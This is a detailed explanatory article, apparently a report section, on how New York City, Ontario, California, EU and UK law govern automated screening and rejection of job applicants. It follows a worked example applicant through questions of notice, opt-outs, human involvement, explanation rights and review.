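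Notice can still affect employers. One company told Wright and colleagues that it uses these tools elsewhere but not in hiring for New York City jobs, to comply with the law. The researchers think the law is most likely to do good by making employers stop and ask what their software does and whether they need it. Ontario's rule may prompt less of this reflection, because adding one sentence to a job posting requires less thought than an audit.

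However, the sentence could be useful later. An Ontario applicant who kept the postings would know which employers said they used AI, though not what it did with her application. The people invited to join the Workday case had no such statements to consult.

### A reply before the rejection is final

Gleb Tsipursky, a behavioural scientist who runs a consultancy, told Wilson that disclosure does not answer a harder question: "What happens when the system gets me wrong?" He proposes that the tool explain why an applicant seems not to fit, and that the applicant be able to respond before the rejection becomes final. The response would count as evidence in the applicant's favour. Ines, for example, would read that the software had found three years of payroll work, and could reply that it had misread a date.

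This is close to the procedure in the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which also leaves time for a correction while the job is still open. Tsipursky's version would add a reason and would apply whether or not an outside company had supplied a report.

The difficulty is the number of replies, since rejected applicants have nothing to lose by responding. If a fifth of the 950 in the payroll example replied, the recruiter would have 190 replies to read, which would take nearly 16 hours at five minutes each. The employer could have the software rescore the applicants instead, but then an applicant could gain a place by claiming experience she does not have, and still no person would have considered her case. Tsipursky did not tell Wilson who should read the replies. The proposal would be most practical if it covered only factual errors that a recruiter can check against the CV in a minute, as with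 Ines's dates. It would do little for an applicant whose CV the software read correctly and ranked 51st.

### California from January 2027

The California Privacy Protection Agency, the state's privacy regulator, has issued rules that apply to hiring, among other decisions. Its *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action* includes them as new sections 7200 and 7220 to 7222 of the state's regulations. They cover only businesses subject to the state's consumer privacy law. According to Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, these are businesses that have annual revenue above roughly $28 million, process the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing such information. Littler, an employment law firm, describes the affected employers as generally mid-sized to large and for-profit.

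Even these employers are exempt if a person is genuinely involved in the decision. As Zweifel-Keegan explains, the person must understand the tool's output well enough to use it, examine it along with anything else relevant, and have the power to decide differently. A recruiter who sorts the list by grade and never opens Ines's application does not seem to have met the second requirement in her case. Because the test depends on human involvement and does not require machine learning, the rules would probably cover a simple knockout rule too, unlike in New York City.

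The employer must give notice before or when it collects the information it plans to process. The notice must describe the categories of information that affect the tool's output, the kind of output, how the employer uses it and what part people play. It must also explain the rights to opt out and to get access, state that the employer may not retaliate, and describe how the employer would decide about someone who opted out.

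The access right is more useful to Ines than anything in the other two laws. On request, the employer must tell her how the tool processed her information, what output it produced and how the employer used it. Bass, Berry & Sims' *Navigating the CPPA’s New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making* adds that she can learn whether the algorithm was the sole factor or people intervened. She would find out that she got a C, and perhaps that the software had counted three years of experience. But she has to think to ask, whereas Colorado will require employers to send some of this information to everyone they reject. California's regulations also do not mention correcting the data, though the privacy law includes a general right to correction.

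The opt-out has two large exceptions. First, an employer need not offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* notes that the employer must clearly describe how to appeal, and Ogletree Deakins notes that the reviewer must be qualified. Second, an employer need not offer either an opt-out or an appeal if it uses the tool solely to assess whether applicants are able to do the job, provided that the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate.

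The hiring exception could cover much CV screening, since employers can usually say that they are assessing ability to do the job. It might not cover a tool that also predicts how long someone will stay. Applicants will find it hard to check whether a tool works or discriminates, because they can't see patterns across applications from their own results. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes a Stanford study of more than four million applications to 150 employers, which found that a leading hiring platform disadvantaged Black and Asian applicants. The researchers estimated that equal recommendation rates would have advanced about 40,000 more applications from qualified Black and Asian candidates.

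In July 2026, PYMNTS reported that California lawmakers were advancing bills on transparency, testing and governance for both employers and developers of these tools. A bill in the New York State Senate would forbid employers to screen CVs with an automated system unless a "meaningful human review" of its output comes before any adverse decision. None of the three laws requires human involvement.

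The table applies the three laws to Ines, assuming that she lives where each law applies and that the employer is large enough to be covered.

| Ines's situation | New York City | Ontario | California from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five-year rule rejects her: does she get advance notice? | Apparently not | Only if the rule counts as AI | Probably |
| The recruiter stops reading before reaching her C: does she get advance notice? | Only if the grade outweighed every other factor | Yes, if AI produced the grade | Probably |
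| Can she find out her grade? | No | No | Yes, if she asks |
| Can she insist that a person assess her? | No | No | Not if the hiring exception applies |

### Is an opt-out worth using?

Some companies offer an opt-out to applicants whom New York City's law does not cover. Joseph Fuller, a Harvard Business School professor who has studied screening software, warned in the *Wall Street Journal* that people who opt out are "more or less guaranteed not to be looked at". NYSSCPA, which relays the remark, explains that companies do not have to review every application. Fuller was giving his judgement and cited no figures on what happened to applicants who opted out.

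The payroll example suggests that he has a point. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 applicants opt out. Reading all their applications would take the recruiter 3 hours and 20 minutes and use up 40 of the 50 she has time for, which she is unlikely to accept for 4% of the applicants. Suppose instead that she gives them a proportional share of her time and reads two of their applications, picked at random. Each person who opted out then has a 5% chance of having their application read. A qualified applicant scored by the fairly good tool would have a chance of about 20%. Opting out would therefore reduce a qualified applicant's chance by three-quarters, although nobody meant to penalise them.

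Opting out can still be the right choice for someone who has reason to expect the software to misjudge him. Jeff Sepeta, an IT manager in Chicago who works as a contractor, told the *Journal* he worried that AI would count his short stays in each job against him, whereas he could explain them to a person. If the tool would rank him near the bottom, a 5% chance is an improvement. Ines has no such warning, because she could discover the misread dates only after the software had processed her CV, when it would be too late to opt out. A human review could correct the error if she knew enough to ask for one.

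Applicants also have little to compare the tool with. Wright and colleagues point out that even a clear bias audit would not allow an informed choice, because employers do not have to publish the same figures for their human reviewers, who may be more biased than the software. California's notice will have to describe the alternative process, but applicants will not learn from the description how many of the people who chose that process got an interview.

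Some people opt out for reasons other than improving their chances. Robert Kerans, another IT manager, agreed to AI vetting when he applied to Accenture, which rejected him within 45 minutes. Accenture said that people always make the final decision, but Kerans has decided not to agree to such vetting again. He told the *Journal* that the human connection matters more. Wang and colleagues have measured how much job seekers in general value the option.

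An employer could make the choice fair by having someone read every opted-out application. But the more people opted out, the less time the tool would save, so employers have a reason to keep the option unattractive. California's ban on retaliation may not stop them from doing so. If the recruiter leaves 38 of the 40 opted-out applications unread, it would be hard to call this retaliation, because she leaves 95% of all applications unread.

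## The European Union: when a score counts as a decision, and what must be explained

California's rules let an employer use software to reject applicants if it gives notice and, in some cases, an opt-out or an appeal. European Union law starts with a prohibition. Since May 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has a legal or "similarly significant" effect on them. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, treats this right as a ban that binds companies whether or not anyone objects.

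### Article 22 applied to a rejection

Suppose Ines applies for the payroll job in Vienna and is rejected. The rejection is plainly a decision, and regulators read that word broadly. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, says in its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) that even an online platform's choice of what content to show a user may be a decision under Article 22, particularly if it can have serious consequences for that person. A ranked list that puts Ines below the point where the recruiter stops reading has more obvious consequences than most news feeds.

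Whether the decision is "solely" automated is harder to settle. If the five-year rule rejects Ines, the decision is solely automated because nobody looked at her application. A person wrote the rule but decided nothing about her. The rule uses no AI, but Article 22 does not require any, so it covers knockout questions that New York City's law seems to miss. Article 22 does not apply if a recruiter reads her application, considers the grade along with everything else and turns her down. It still applies if the recruiter only clicks to confirm the software's answer. Guidelines that the EDPB endorsed in 2018 require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the result, and the UK's regulator has since applied this test to recruiters.

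Ines's application, which was graded C and never read, falls between these cases. The employer could claim human involvement because someone chose when to stop reading, and someone may have started the batch process that declined everyone left. But the grade decided the outcome for Ines, because nobody considered her application and nothing in it that the software failed to score could have helped her.

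The remaining test is whether the rejection has a legal or similarly significant effect on the applicant. She had no legal right to the job, so the rejection probably has no legal effect, but it is easy to argue that losing the chance of a job is similarly significant. The GDPR's preamble gives "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" as an example of what Article 22 is about. The preamble is not binding, but the 2018 guidelines also list decisions that deny someone an employment opportunity.

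If the rejection meets all three tests, the employer needs one of three exceptions.

The first is that the automated decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person. The 2018 guidelines describe an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications and may have no practical way to find suitable people without first using software to sift out irrelevant applications. The payroll employer has 1,000. Reading them all at five minutes each would take about 83 hours, or two weeks of one person's time, which is expensive but possible. The five-year rule might count as sifting out irrelevant applications, but cutting 200 qualified people to 50 does not.

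The second exception applies when a national or EU law authorises the decision and contains safeguards. No general EU law authorises the automated rejection of job applicants.

The third is explicit consent, which the applicant must give freely. Regulators doubt that applicants can consent freely when refusing might mean losing the job. A box that Ines must tick to submit the form would not be enough. If the employer offers her a real alternative, it has in effect created an opt-out, but she can't be sure that anyone reads the applications of people who choose it.

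An employer that relies on the contract or consent exception must still give the applicant at least human intervention, a chance to express her point of view and a way to contest the decision. Human intervention here is a form of human review, because the applicant asks for it after the decision. Ines could write that the software had misread her dates, and someone able to change the result would have to check. The employer normally has a month to respond, or up to three months for complex requests, and need not keep the job open in the meantime. If no exception applies, the automated rejection was unlawful, and she can complain to a regulator or sue.

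Breaking the ban can lead to large fines. The EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* describes how Uber's software suspended drivers' accounts because of suspected fraud or low ratings, and closed some permanently when the ratings stayed low. The Dutch regulator found that these decisions were fully automated and that Uber had not told drivers enough about them. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed against the fine. The investigation covered events between 2018 and 2022 and began after 171 French drivers complained through a human rights organisation. Those drivers knew they had lost their accounts and could easily show the loss of income, whereas a rejected applicant like Mobley usually has much less evidence.

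### When the score is the decision

Many vendors say that they only supply information and that employers decide. SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, made a similar argument after a bank refused a loan to a person whom the court papers call OQ. The bank had received negative information about OQ from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and asked it to delete incorrect entries. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said that its customers made the decisions.

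The Court of Justice rejected this argument in December 2023. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract with the person. According to the German court that referred the case, an insufficient score almost always led to a refusal.

The Court was concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, Article 22 would not apply to SCHUFA. OQ could not then demand an explanation from SCHUFA, which knew how the score was calculated, and the bank could not give one because it did not know.

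The ruling is about credit scores, so applying it to hiring is an inference, but its wording fits. An employment contract is a contractual relationship, and a grade that predicts how well someone suits a job resembles a score that predicts whether they will repay a loan. The main question would be how strongly the employer draws on the grade. In the payroll example, the answer differs between applicants. The recruiter reads the top 50 applications and may reach her own view of each, so the grade does not decide which of those applicants get an interview, but it alone rules out the other 950. The employer could truthfully say that a person makes every hiring decision, even though almost every rejection followed from a score.

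If the grade is the decision, who clicked "decline" afterwards matters less, and the employer would do better to show that the recruiter regularly opened applications with low grades and advanced some of them. Recruiting software may record this, but applicants cannot see those records. The Court did not say how much reliance counts as "strong".

Many vendors also have a different legal role from SCHUFA's. The GDPR places most duties on the *controller*, which decides why and how to use personal data, and fewer on a *processor*, which handles data on the controller's behalf. SCHUFA compiled its own files and was a controller. A vendor that scores only the CVs an employer sends it, on that employer's instructions, is probably a processor. The employer is then responsible for both the score and the rejection, so the gap in protection that concerned the Court doesn't arise. Not understanding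 the software is no excuse for the employer, because its vendor must help it answer applicants' requests.

A vendor that adds data from other sources, as the plaintiffs in California say Eightfold does, looks more like SCHUFA. If the vendor decides what data to collect and how to use it, it could be a controller with its own duties under Article 22.

### Is there a right to an explanation?

When the EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, scholars disagreed about whether it gave people any right to an explanation. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued that it did. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi disagreed, pointing out that only the preamble mentions an explanation of the decision reached, and that legislators had removed such a right from the binding text. Articles 13 to 15 do require "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, but they read this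 as a general description of the system, not the reasons for one person's result. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles argued that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their other rights, such as the right to contest.

The Court of Justice came close to that last view in February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her credit as insufficient. She asked how the assessment worked. The company resisted, citing trade secrets, and the dispute went through several Austrian authorities and courts before reaching the Court of Justice.

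The Court held that Article 15 gives people a "genuine right to an explanation". The company must explain, concisely and in a form the person can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to their data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step in the calculation would suffice. The Court suggested that a counterfactual explanation, which tells the person how far a change in their data would have changed the result, might be enough.

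Neither a general description of the software nor a page of model weights would therefore be enough for Ines. An adequate answer might say that the software counted three years of payroll work, that experience affected the grade more than anything else, and that five years would have given her a B. She would also need the employer to tell her whether the recruiter read any applications graded B, because a better grade would help only if the recruiter then read her application. Privacy International has used CV-scoring software to test whether it is technically possible to produce reliable explanations of this kind from a complex model.

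The Court also held that the GDPR does not permit Austria's rule on trade secrets, which generally excluded access to information when disclosure would endanger a business secret. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. A vendor can therefore protect the details of its model but cannot refuse every explanation. This process is much less useful to someone who still wants the job, because a dispute before a regulator will usually last longer than the vacancy.

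The right to an explanation in the Dun & Bradstreet case is limited to decisions that meet the tests of Article 22, including scores on which someone else draws strongly. If a recruiter really considered Ines's application, this right does not clearly apply. The applicant also has to ask for the explanation. Employers must tell people about such automated decisions when collecting their data, but the GDPR does not require the rejection email to mention software. The explanation covers how the software used her data, but not why the employer preferred fifty other people.

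Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale raised a different objection in 2017, which the judgments do not answer. They argued that people harmed by an automated decision mostly want someone to do something about it, and that an explanation is probably not the remedy they want. They saw more promise in auditing. Their argument fits an applicant who gets a correct explanation and still has no job, but it is less persuasive for Ines, who needs the explanation to discover that there is something to put right.

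She may be able to discover the error even without Article 22. Anyone can ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds about them and have inaccurate facts corrected, whether or not a person made the decision. Her grade and the software's note that she has three years' experience are both personal data. Requesting them could be simpler than disputing whether the rejection was "solely" automated, but correcting the dates would not by itself oblige the employer to reconsider her.

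### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. Its high-risk category includes systems meant to "analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates". The act exempts some systems that do only minor preparatory work, but not those that profile people, so a tool that grades applicants could not be exempt. The act does not cover the five-year rule, because its definition of AI is not meant to include software that only follows rules written by people.

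Vendors have to check their training data for bias, document how the system works and design it so that people can oversee it. Employers must assign that oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. Those people should understand the system's limits, be aware of the temptation to over-rely on its output, and be able to disregard or reverse that output. The act does not require them to read each application, so a trained recruiter who monitors the grades and can override them might meet the oversight requirement without opening Ines's CV. Wang and colleagues point out that a nominal human role gives the applicant nothing to invoke, and that reviewers in that role may defer to the recommendation they are supposed to check.

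Two duties benefit applicants more directly. First, employers must tell people when a high-risk system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them. The act does not prescribe any wording, so a sentence in the job posting, as in Ontario, might be enough.

Article 86 adds a right to an explanation. It covers decisions based on a high-risk system's output that have legal or similarly significant effects, if the person affected considers that the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. On request, the employer must explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22, this right does not require the decision to be solely automated, so an employer could not avoid it by having a recruiter look at the grade and agree. But Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, and it does not include a right to have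 the decision reviewed.

The table compares the two laws in three versions of Ines's rejection.

| What happened to Ines | Does Article 22 restrict the decision? | Explanation under the GDPR? | Explanation under Article 86, once usable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five-year rule rejected her | Yes | Yes, on request | No, because the rule is not AI |
| The recruiter stopped reading before reaching her C | Probably | Probably, on request | Only if the GDPR does not already give one |
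| The recruiter read her application, considered the grade and rejected her | No, unless the recruiter drew strongly on the grade | Not clearly, but she can ask for her data | Probably, if the decision was based on the grade |

The high-risk duties for recruitment systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but will now begin on 2 December 2027 because EU governments and Parliament agreed to simplify and delay parts of the act. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* reports that member states' representatives confirmed the deal on 13 May, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports the Council's final approval at the end of June. The duties will cover a tool on the market before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. Vendors update their products often, so this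 exemption may not protect older tools for long.

An applicant probably cannot use Article 86 before December 2027 either. She could argue that it has applied since August 2026, because it is in a separate part of the act, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the delay includes the rules that classify a screening tool as high-risk. Since February 2025, the act has banned employers from using AI to infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, and the European Commission's guidelines apply the ban to recruitment too.

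### Has Article 22 changed?

Article 22 has not changed since 2018. The 2026 changes to the AI Act did not amend it, but a companion proposal published by the Commission in November 2025 would. The Commission wanted to replace the general right with a list of cases in which solely automated decisions are allowed. Its version of the contract exception could apply even if a person were able to make the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

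Governments in the Council resisted part of the change. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note from April, describes a compromise that keeps the prohibition and its limited exceptions. The compromise would also state in the preamble that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if software is not the only way to make it. This is a smaller change than the Commission's, but the payroll employer could no longer lose the argument merely because a recruiter could have read all 1,000 applications in 83 hours. The employer would still have to show that the automated decision was necessary in some weaker sense, and give Ines human review if she asked.

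Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but negotiations cannot start until Parliament adopts its own (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026). In June, a draft from two parliamentary committees largely preserved the safeguards on automated decisions that an earlier parliamentary text had proposed, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

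The proposal could also affect ordinary access requests, because the Commission would let companies refuse requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. An employer might accuse an applicant of such abuse for collecting evidence for a discrimination claim, which is one of the more valuable uses of the right. *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (Turki, 2026) reports on a European Trade Union Institute study, which concluded that the Commission's plan would weaken employees' data protection rights. Uber drivers, for instance, have used access requests to defend their rights as workers.

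### Regulators turn to hiring in 2027

Regulators can require employers to disclose what applicants cannot see, such as whether anyone opened an application and how often recruiters depart from the grades. On 11 November 2026 the EDPB announced that its sixth coordinated enforcement action, planned for 2027, will cover automated decisions in recruitment, with or without AI. It will focus on the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions and the related right of access, as they apply to tools that screen candidates.

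National regulators can choose whether to take part, and the board said they would join in the weeks after the announcement. It has given no start date beyond "in the course of 2027". In earlier actions, participating regulators mostly sent organisations questionnaires, though some opened formal investigations, and the board published a joint report. If this one works the same way, it could produce the first comparable evidence from several countries on how many rejections a person has really considered. It would also reach employers whose applicants never complained, which New York City's complaint-based enforcement has mostly failed to do. But applicants in countries whose regulators don't take part will have to rely on their own requests and complaints.

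## The United Kingdom: when a recruiter's part in the decision is real

EU regulators will start examining automated recruitment in 2027. Their British counterpart, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), began asking employers about their screening tools in March 2025 and published its findings a year later. In the meantime, Parliament replaced the rule those employers were supposed to follow.

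### From a ban to safeguards

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, including Article 22, which banned most solely automated decisions. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D, which took full effect on 5 February 2026. An employer may now let software reject applicants even if none of the old exceptions for contracts, legal authority and explicit consent applies. It needs only a lawful basis, as it would for any use of personal data. The ICO explains in the *Introduction* to its recruitment report that this basis can be the employer's legitimate interests, if they pass a three-part test.

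An example from an older ICO draft, *Automated decision-making and profiling for recruitment and selection*, shows how much has changed. An IT company has software mark an aptitude test, then drops the lower-scoring half of the candidates without anyone considering their overall performance. The ICO called this unlawful unless an exception applied. The company can now do it if it provides four safeguards. It must have measures that:

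1. give the applicant information about the decision;
2. let her make representations, which means putting her side of the case;
3. let her obtain human intervention;
4. let her contest the decision.

Under the first safeguard, the employer tells the applicant about an adverse outcome and explains it. The third is human review. Under EU law the applicant has to ask for an explanation, but a British employer has to offer one. In its 2026 draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What are the ADM safeguards?*, the ICO tells organisations to explain the actual outcome and the aspects of the person's case that influenced it, not just repeat the privacy notice.

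A stricter rule still applies to sensitive data, such as health, ethnicity and trade union membership. Software alone may not make a significant decision based even partly on such data unless either the person has explicitly consented, or a contract or law requires the decision and there is also a substantial public interest. Some employers may not expect this rule to affect them. If Ines's CV mentions that she kept the accounts for her union branch, and the tool uses that line in grading her, the employer may need to meet one of those conditions.

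### What 37 employers told the regulator

For its report, *Recruitment rewired*, the ICO contacted 37 employers it thought were likely to use screening tools. It found them through web searches and customer stories on vendors' websites, then checked their privacy notices and careers pages for signs of automated decisions. It met 16 by video and corresponded with the other 21. The employers took part voluntarily. The ICO does not name them, and it did not study what happened to their applicants.

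Most of the employers said their tools only supported human decisions. Typically, a hiring manager looked at candidates' scores on a dashboard and chose who went on to the next stage. But the employers could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. In the report's central chapter, *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO says it often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates.

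The ICO concluded that 16 of the 37 were probably making solely automated decisions, and all 16 agreed to act on its recommendations. The 37 were chosen because they were likely to use these tools, so the 43% share is not an estimate for British employers in general.

The finding casts doubt on surveys of whether employers automate decisions. The ICO's draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), cites a government estimate that 1% of businesses, and 10% of large ones, did so in 2024. It notes that many organisations class their systems as "decision support", and infers that the true figure is low because people are still involved. The recruitment findings suggest instead that the true figure is higher, since many employers that described their tools as decision support were letting the tools decide. The background-checking company Zinc, quoted by the ICO,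 asked more directly about rejections and found that 37% of 1,000 British HR and recruitment professionals automated them entirely.

The old ban had evidently not stopped the practice, because the ICO did nearly all of this work while the ban was in force. The ban also gave employers a reason to insist that a person was involved, since a decision made without one could be unlawful. Under the new rule, employers who admit that no person was involved only have to explain the decision and handle objections, so more of them may be willing to admit it. But Ines can no longer argue that the employer should not have let software reject her. Her protection now depends on the employer recognising that the decision was automated, and on her objecting to it.

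### One vacancy, two kinds of decision

Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The safeguards apply to a decision taken "in relation to a data subject", the person the data describes. The payroll employer therefore made 1,000 decisions, one for each applicant. The recruiter took part in 50 of them, including the rejections of people whose applications she read and didn't like, but she took no part in the decision about Ines.

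The recruiter did not decide about every applicant by filling the shortlist, though an employer might argue that choosing 50 people and rejecting 950 are the same act. She compared those 50 only with each other. If Ines's CV had been replaced with a far better one but her grade had stayed at C, the recruiter would have made the same choices, whereas a different CV from someone on the shortlist might have changed them.

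The employer could also point out that nothing prevented the recruiter from opening Ines's application. One of the ICO's case studies shows that being able to intervene isn't enough, even though the ICO asks whether a person "can exercise real influence" over the decision. In the case study, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager can see every candidate's score and answers, and she has been trained to review all the scores. In practice she concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO considers that she has "rubber-stamped" the red candidates' rejections, which are therefore solely automated.

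The wording of the Act supports this reading. For the intelligence services, the same section treats a decision as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". Parliament chose a stricter test for employers, which requires meaningful human involvement. Anyone applying this stricter test must also consider how far the decision relies on profiling, and a grade that predicts how well someone suits a job is a form of profiling.

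### Sampling, skimming and approving in bulk

The ICO gives more detailed criteria in another part of its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The person involved should review the decision while the result can still change, be able to influence it, and have the authority to alter it. She should also be trained to understand the system's logic and limitations, and consider the data and factors behind the decision. She should meet these criteria for every decision she makes about someone, and the employer should record what she did.

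Suppose the payroll recruiter has read the top 50 applications and then opens another 50, picked at random from the remaining 950. The ICO treats ad hoc spot checks as insufficient, because some decisions never receive a check. If she properly considers the 50 in her sample, she has been involved in those decisions, but the other 900 are still automated. The sample would also show the employer that the tool was passing over many people who could do the job. The fairly good tool in the example left 160 qualified people among the 950, so a random 50 would contain about eight of them. The other 152 or so would gain nothing unless the employer then changed something.

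If instead she looks briefly at all 950, whether she counts as involved depends on what she looks at. The ICO sets no minimum time. At twenty seconds each, she would need a little over five hours. If she spends the twenty seconds on the grade, she has done no more than the manager who glanced at the reds. If she opens each CV and checks the fact that lowered the grade, she might notice that the software had misread Ines's dates, and the employer would have a better claim that the recruiter was involved. But twenty seconds is hardly enough to assess a whole career. In the example that the ICO accepts, a recruiter goes through every candidate's score, profile and interview answers, has CVs and other material to hand, and then decides about each person. Even a recruiter who reads everything may defer to the grade, a possibility that researchers have tested in experiments.

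Approving the list in bulk is the easiest case. If the recruiter selects the 950 names and clicks "decline", the software has rejected them, and the ICO says explicitly that a manager's click does not change this. But her consideration is what counts, so if she had already weighed each application and noted her view, she could reject them all with a single click and the decisions would still be hers.

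Two other kinds of human work do not count either. Someone may have chosen the skills the tool looks for and set their weights, but this happened before Ines applied and could not alter the result in her case. If the recruiter reads the application only after the rejection email has gone out, she may be carrying out a human review, but she is too late to take part in the original decision.

Under these distinctions, two people with the same score can have different rights. If the manager in the case study reads one amber candidate's answers and skips another's before rejecting both, only the second has had an automated rejection, and neither candidate can tell which happened. An employer that cannot keep track of which answers its staff have read would be safer offering the safeguards to everyone it rejects.

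### Knockout questions

The ICO does not apply any of this to simple knockout rules, which some employers call "kill questions". Its *Key findings* says that filtering people by a yes-or-no answer, such as whether they have the right to work in the UK, is not a "decision". The software enforces a fixed rule and does not evaluate or analyse anything about the candidate. If Ines enters four years' experience and the rule requires five, she would apparently get neither an explanation nor a human review under Article 22C.

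If the software works out her experience from the dates in her CV, it has analysed her information, and the rejection is probably a decision even though the rule is the same. A cut-off score is also a fixed rule, but the software applies it to a score it produced by analysis. The ICO's advice to applicants, *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026), uses rejection below a set threshold as its example of an automated decision.

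The legislation doesn't define "decision", so the regulator drew this line itself. The practical case for it is that a person wrote the rule, and an applicant who answered "no" to a question about the right to work can usually guess why she was rejected. But she may have clicked the wrong box, or the rule may have been wrong for the job, and she would have no right under these provisions to have a person review the rejection.

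### When nobody can read 10,000 applications

Employers can reply that nobody has time to read every application. The older ICO draft accepts this for a graduate scheme with so many applicants that sifting them without software is impractical. One company in the ICO's report receives around 10,000 applications a year for 100 apprentice and graduate jobs. At five minutes each, reading them would take one person about 833 hours, or 22 working weeks.

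The ICO accepts that tools designed to save labour necessarily reduce human involvement, and it does not require employers to read everything. Employers can either meaningfully involve a person in the decision about every candidate, or admit that the software is deciding and provide the safeguards. They can't involve a person only with the high scorers and then treat the whole process as human.

The safeguards take much less time than reading every application. Suppose the company's recruiters read the 500 applications with the highest scores, which takes about 42 hours, and the software rejects the other 9,500. If one in ten of the rejected applicants asked for a review, the reviews would take another 79 hours, for a total of 121. If half of them asked, the total would be about 437 hours, just over half the time needed to read all 10,000. An employer that wanted people to make all the decisions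 could also close the vacancy once it had as many applications as its staff could read, although this would favour people who apply early.

To apply the safeguards at this volume, the company would tell applicants in advance that software makes the decision. Its rejection email would give the factors that counted in each case and explain how to object. A trained reviewer would then need the CV, the data the software used, anything new the applicant sent, and the authority to change the result. The ICO's draft normally gives the employer a month to act on a request, as in the EU. The ICO also advises employers to monitor how often reviewers change decisions, since frequent reversals may mean the tool is faulty. Random checks by staff do not replace this process, because the applicant has to be able to start it herself.

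The older ICO draft also describes a bank or similar firm that receives 20,000 applications for its graduate scheme and uses software to remove people who don't meet the minimum criteria. The software is 99.9% accurate, and the ICO calculates that it will probably remove 20 suitable candidates. Twenty is the maximum, since some of the errors could be unsuitable people whom the software let through. The firm tells applicants what the software does, so that anyone who was removed despite meeting the criteria knows to challenge the decision.

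This works because applicants can check themselves against a minimum standard. It works less well for a ranking. Ines may know that she is qualified, but so are 199 others, and she cannot tell whether she belonged in the top 50. If a reviewer finds that she did, the employer has to add a 51st place or take one from someone else, and it has to act while the job is still open. Under the older draft, employers should correct errors before they unfairly eliminate applicants, which for many vacancies will mean answering in days. An employer could prepare by holding back a few interview slots until the first reviews are done.

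### What applicants are told, and what they can ask for

Few of the employers had such a process. In *Transparency and safeguards*, the ICO describes one employer whose privacy policy said only that screening "may be automated". Another had an online form for requesting human review, but never directed candidates to the policy that linked to it. A third used a chatbot to interview candidates and let software decide who would get an in-person meeting. Its emails told candidates about the decision and their right to human review, but it had no way to handle their requests.

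The ICO is not entirely consistent about what employers did offer. In *Key findings* it reports that many had standard procedures for contesting recruitment decisions, but in the chapter on safeguards it mentions two that offered human review as a general way of settling disputes. Either way, employers that did not think their decisions were automated had not set up the safeguards for automated decisions.

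The ICO advises jobseekers that they can ask how the employer reached an automated decision, give their own point of view, contest the result and request that a person review it. Ines would do best to ask first whether anyone considered her application before the employer rejected it. If nobody did, she can ask what the software recorded about her experience, correct the dates and request a review. If the employer says a recruiter was involved, she can still request her data and use the ICO's criteria to ask specific questions, such as whether the recruiter opened her CV.

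Employers almost always told the ICO that rejected candidates rarely queried or contested decisions, and the ICO says it cannot tell why from its evidence. Many candidates may not have known that software had rejected them or that they could ask for a review, so their silence doesn't necessarily mean they were satisfied. Requests for review may become more common if rejection emails begin to mention the option.

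If the employer ignores her, Ines can go to court or complain to the ICO, which can impose fines. The ICO may not act on her complaint, however. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reports that critics have accused the ICO of ignoring thousands of data protection complaints and have threatened it with legal action.

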